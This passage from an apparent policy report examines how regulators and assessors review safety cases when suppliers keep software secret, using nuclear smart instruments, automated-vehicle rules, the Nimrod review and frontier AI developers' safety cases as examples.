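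| Fog rule | Full | Full, with the reason for it | Full |
| Stopping-distance argument | Summary | Full | Full |
| Trial results | Summary | Full, including failures | Full, with raw sensor records |
| How to stop and restart the shuttle | Emergency stop only | Full, with training | Full, with evidence that attendants can do it |
| Detection software and its settings | Nothing | Nothing | Inspection at the vendor's office |

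The operator learns the fog rule and the reason for it without seeing any code. The reviewer also needs the raw records, because the half-second reaction time might be an average that includes some much slower cases. If the vendor will not show them, the reviewer can reject the claim or approve the shuttle only for clear weather.

### Smart instruments in British nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with suppliers that refuse to show their code. Manufacturers are replacing the simple instruments that measure pressure or flow with "smart" ones, which contain a processor and software. A plant can adjust a few settings on a smart instrument but cannot change what it does. One such sensor had 16,000 lines of code for measurement and 100,000 more for communication, according to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear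 reactors* (2026), a common position of nuclear authorities and technical bodies from nine countries.

The task force lists intellectual property as one of several obstacles to getting design documents. A review might also expose faults in the supplier's products, and it takes up staff time. Some suppliers argue that an existing certificate should be enough. Nuclear plants buy so few instruments that they have little bargaining power.

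*Assessment and Qualification of Smart Sensors* (Guerra, Bishop and colleagues, 2010) describes similar difficulties from the assessors' side. The assessors obtained source code from most of the manufacturers they worked with, but only after several meetings over many months. The manufacturers worried about the cost of routine assessments and generally liked the idea of a customer-funded package of evidence. Payment may therefore secure access in some cases where a legal argument about trade secrets would not. But these manufacturers had agreed to cooperate, so their attitudes may not be typical.

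In Britain, a nuclear plant's operator must make the safety case, even for equipment it did not design. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, sets out two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means the supplier developed the equipment well. "Independent confidence-building" means people outside the supplier have searched the finished product for faults.

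British operators commonly assess production excellence with Emphasis, a questionnaire based on IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics. The supplier provides answers and documents, and an independent assessor reviews them and usually audits the supplier. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, followed this process for an Endress+Hauser flowmeter and checked the evidence at the manufacturer's premises in Switzerland. Parkes (2022) notes in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* that operators often need non-disclosure agreements to get this evidence.

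Assessors expect to find gaps, because few suppliers can show that they followed the whole standard. Nuclear Engineering International gives examples of how to fill them, including extra tests and a review of staff CVs. A CV shows that a capable person wrote the software but is weak evidence that the software works.

The independent checks include laboratory tests, tests after installation, records of earlier use and, for more important instruments, analysis of the source code. Most members of the task force recommend basing the level of access on the reliability the plant needs.

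| Failures allowed when the plant needs the instrument | Access to source code |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | May be unnecessary |
| 1 in 100 | Expected, with substitutes if the supplier refuses |
| 1 in 1,000 | Required |

An operator that wants to use a substitute must show that it tried to get the code and that no simpler or already approved instrument would do. It can then test the instrument statistically, on a large random sample of the situations it would face in the plant. By ONR's figures, about 46,000 tests without a failure support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, with 99% confidence. One in 10,000 is also the best reliability ONR would normally accept for any single computer-based safety system. By the same arithmetic, a claim of one failure in 100 needs about 460 tests without a failure, which is feasible for many instruments.

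The task force's least preferred option is to use different instruments for the same job. If two instruments each fail on 5% of demands and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only 0.25% of demands. But if a shared cause, such as the same flawed software library, accounts for one of those five percentage points, both fail on about 1.2% of demands, and the pair misses a target of 1 failure in 100 demands. Ruling out a shared cause may require some knowledge of the secret designs, so the task force also expects the operator to audit the manufacturers.

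Guerra and colleagues give an example of a fault that outside tests would probably miss. An instrument's main program copies the record of current errors to add a minor error. Before it writes the copy back, an urgent routine interrupts and records a safety error. The main program then writes back its old copy, which erases the safety error. This happens only if the two errors occur within a tiny fraction of a second of each other, but someone with the code can find the fault by listing the data that both routines change.

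ONR accepts some of this risk for less important equipment. It sorts equipment into three safety classes and may approve an instrument in the lowest class without source code if the operator does more testing. In the middle class it expects code analysis, but may accept statistical testing instead if every reasonable request for the code has failed. When it reviewed the proposed UK HPR1000 reactor, ONR judged that the designers had a suitable method for smart instruments and had shown it could work in practice. That is evidence that a strict regulator can cope with commercial secrecy, though it does not show how many faults the method misses.

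Independent certificates can help, since a supplier may be willing to open its files once for a certifier but not for every customer. The task force warns that certificates often rest on assumptions the buyer cannot see, and that they lose much of their value if the buyer has a different version of the software from the one certified. It expects operators to read the detailed report and be competent to judge it themselves.

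### Rules for automated vehicles

Regulators are now adopting safety cases for automated vehicles, but they differ in how much power they give the reviewer.

| Rule | Stage | Who reads the case | Power to demand evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard since 2020 | An independent assessor, who may work for the same company | None in law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | A national approval authority and its technical experts | Yes, before approval |
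| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 | Government authorities | Yes, with criminal penalties for false or withheld safety information |
| UN regulation | Adopted in June 2026 but not yet binding | The authority that grants approval | Yes |
| US federal programme | Proposed in January 2025 | An independent assessor and NHTSA | Only over companies that volunteer |
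| California permit rules | Proposed in April 2025 | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | Yes, as a condition of a permit |

UL 4600 lists hazards and common mistakes that a safety case for an automated vehicle should address. It does not set a pass mark for driving, and a company can use it without showing the safety case to any regulator.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval procedure for fully automated vehicles in the EU. In European vehicle approval, manufacturers can often keep their most confidential analysis on their own premises and let inspectors read it there. This resembles the supervised code rooms in US lawsuits, except that the inspector can refuse approval. Britain's Act leaves the form of the safety case to later regulations.

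The UN rules have the widest reach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Their two versions have much the same technical content. Countries participating in the UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals, while those using the Global Technical Regulation write the requirements into their own law. The UN Regulation was still pending in December 2026. The United Nations notified governments of it on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

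According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use than on pass-or-fail tests. An authority that doubts the safety case can require demonstrations, audits or more testing, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The quality of the review will therefore depend heavily on the authority's skill and persistence. In spring 2026 officials were still drafting guidance on what evidence to expect.

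Mutual recognition could limit some countries' access to safety cases. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities would extend to countries that receive an approved vehicle. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants approval. If the same is true of access to the safety case, a country may have to admit vehicles whose safety case its officials have never seen, and a manufacturer could apply to the least demanding authority.

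In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. Its 2025 proposal would have offered companies a voluntary programme with independent review of their safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comment on the UN draft. But Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that federal agencies spent the first half of 2026 pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers, so NHTSA seems unlikely to impose a compulsory review soon.

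### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers have adopted the idea of a safety case, mostly without a regulator to review the results. In November 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of arguments it might make about more dangerous future models. Its later risk reports cover real models and come closer to a full safety case. METR has reviewed several of these reports, and an internal Anthropic team also reviewed the 2025 pilot report. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would conduct its own safety case reviews before releasing models that reach its warning thresholds.

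The EU has gone furthest towards having a public authority read developers' safety cases. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable.

Many safety cases rely on an "inability" argument, which holds that a model cannot do serious harm because it lacks the skills. An outside evaluator can test this claim fairly well without learning how the vendor trained the model. Once models acquire those skills, the argument no longer works. The vendor then has to show that its safeguards work, and the evidence for that is often the information it most wants to keep secret.

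### The Nimrod review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that rated this kind of fire improbable.

In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports properly.

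The ministry was entitled to the reports and the adviser could have read them, so trade secrecy did not cause this failure. A right of access does little good if the reviewer does not use it or does not want to find problems.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the people who operate the equipment write more of them. A short case is easier to check, but it may leave out detail that a reviewer of secret software needs. A vendor could avoid this by giving the operator a short document and the reviewer the full file.

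### Arguing towards a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence of safety and explain away evidence of danger. Leveson wants engineers to ask how the system could cause harm and then design those dangers out. In the shuttle example, a vendor seeking approval may collect thousands of clear-weather trials and never test in fog.

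Secrecy makes this bias more dangerous because only the appointed reviewer can point out the missing fog trial. If the design were public, a rival or a researcher could do so too.

Supporters of safety cases reply that a good process includes someone whose job is to attack the argument. British nuclear practice does this through independent checks. If those checks reveal many faults, ONR expects the operator to re-examine how the supplier developed the product, because correcting the known faults may leave similar ones elsewhere. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have also proposed that authors write down every serious doubt about their argument and answer each one. Bloomfield was one of the assessors who worked with Guerra. Their firm, Adelard, sells safety case services, so he has a commercial interest in the method as well as long experience of it.

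These replies answer much of Leveson's criticism when the reviewer is independent and can demand evidence, but much less of it when the case is voluntary and the company's own staff review it. A list of doubts is also limited to what its writers can imagine, and Leveson's kind of hazard analysis is a sensible way to produce one.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The industry's safety record later improved. But the official inquiry had made 106 recommendations, and companies changed their equipment and training at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

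Serious accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether safety has changed. An industry that averages one every five years has about a 14% chance of going a decade without any, even if its safety has not changed.

Defenders of safety cases answer that no controlled trial has tested detailed technical rules either. They also argue that such rules cannot keep up with new technology, whereas a safety case can cover a design that no rule-writer foresaw. That is a good reason to use safety cases for automated vehicles, but it does not show that they work. Regulators could learn more about whether they do by recording which faults reviewers find before approval and which appear only afterwards.

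### What the operator still needs

An operator may receive an approval certificate and still not know how to override the system. Nuclear operators are in a better position than most because they have to make the safety case themselves. Their licence requires them to identify the conditions and limits for safe operation, and the task force expects them to record any limits on how they install, inspect and use an instrument, including the training that staff need. By contrast, a bus company that buys an approved shuttle may never see the manufacturer's safety case.

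Even nuclear operators may not know which of their devices contain software. The task force warns that a supplier may replace a conventional device with a smart one without the customer noticing, and the plant would then depend on software that nobody there had assessed.

Engineers can reduce the need to understand secret control logic by adding a second system that can do the same job. When a plant needs more than one kind of safety system for its most important safety functions, and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer. The plant can then shut down safely even if the software fails in a way that nobody predicted. A shuttle could similarly have an emergency brake that cuts power to the motor without relying on the driving software.

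A backup stops the machine but does not explain why it went wrong. O'Malley (2014), in *Eliminating Black Boxes in Safety Applications*, describes a customer that spent two days finding out why a sealed controller had shut down a boiler. The controller had worked as a safety device, but it gave the operators little or no information. O'Malley's firm sells more open systems, but he also describes an all-night search for a fault in one it had installed, so openness does not guarantee a quick diagnosis. The user is responsible for meeting the safety standard whichever type it buys.

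Some automated vehicles rely on a person to take over when asked. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that, under the UN rules, the vehicle must check that this person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. These rules cover handovers that the system starts, but a person who sees a danger that the system has missed still needs to know how to intervene.

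A reviewer could require the safety case to claim that operators can override the system in time, and to support that claim with evidence from people like those who will use it. For the shuttle, the vendor might ask 20 newly trained attendants to stop it during an unexpected fault. If all 20 succeeded, the reviewer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 14%. If several could not find the control, the reviewer would have good reason to withhold approval, even if the secret software was sound.
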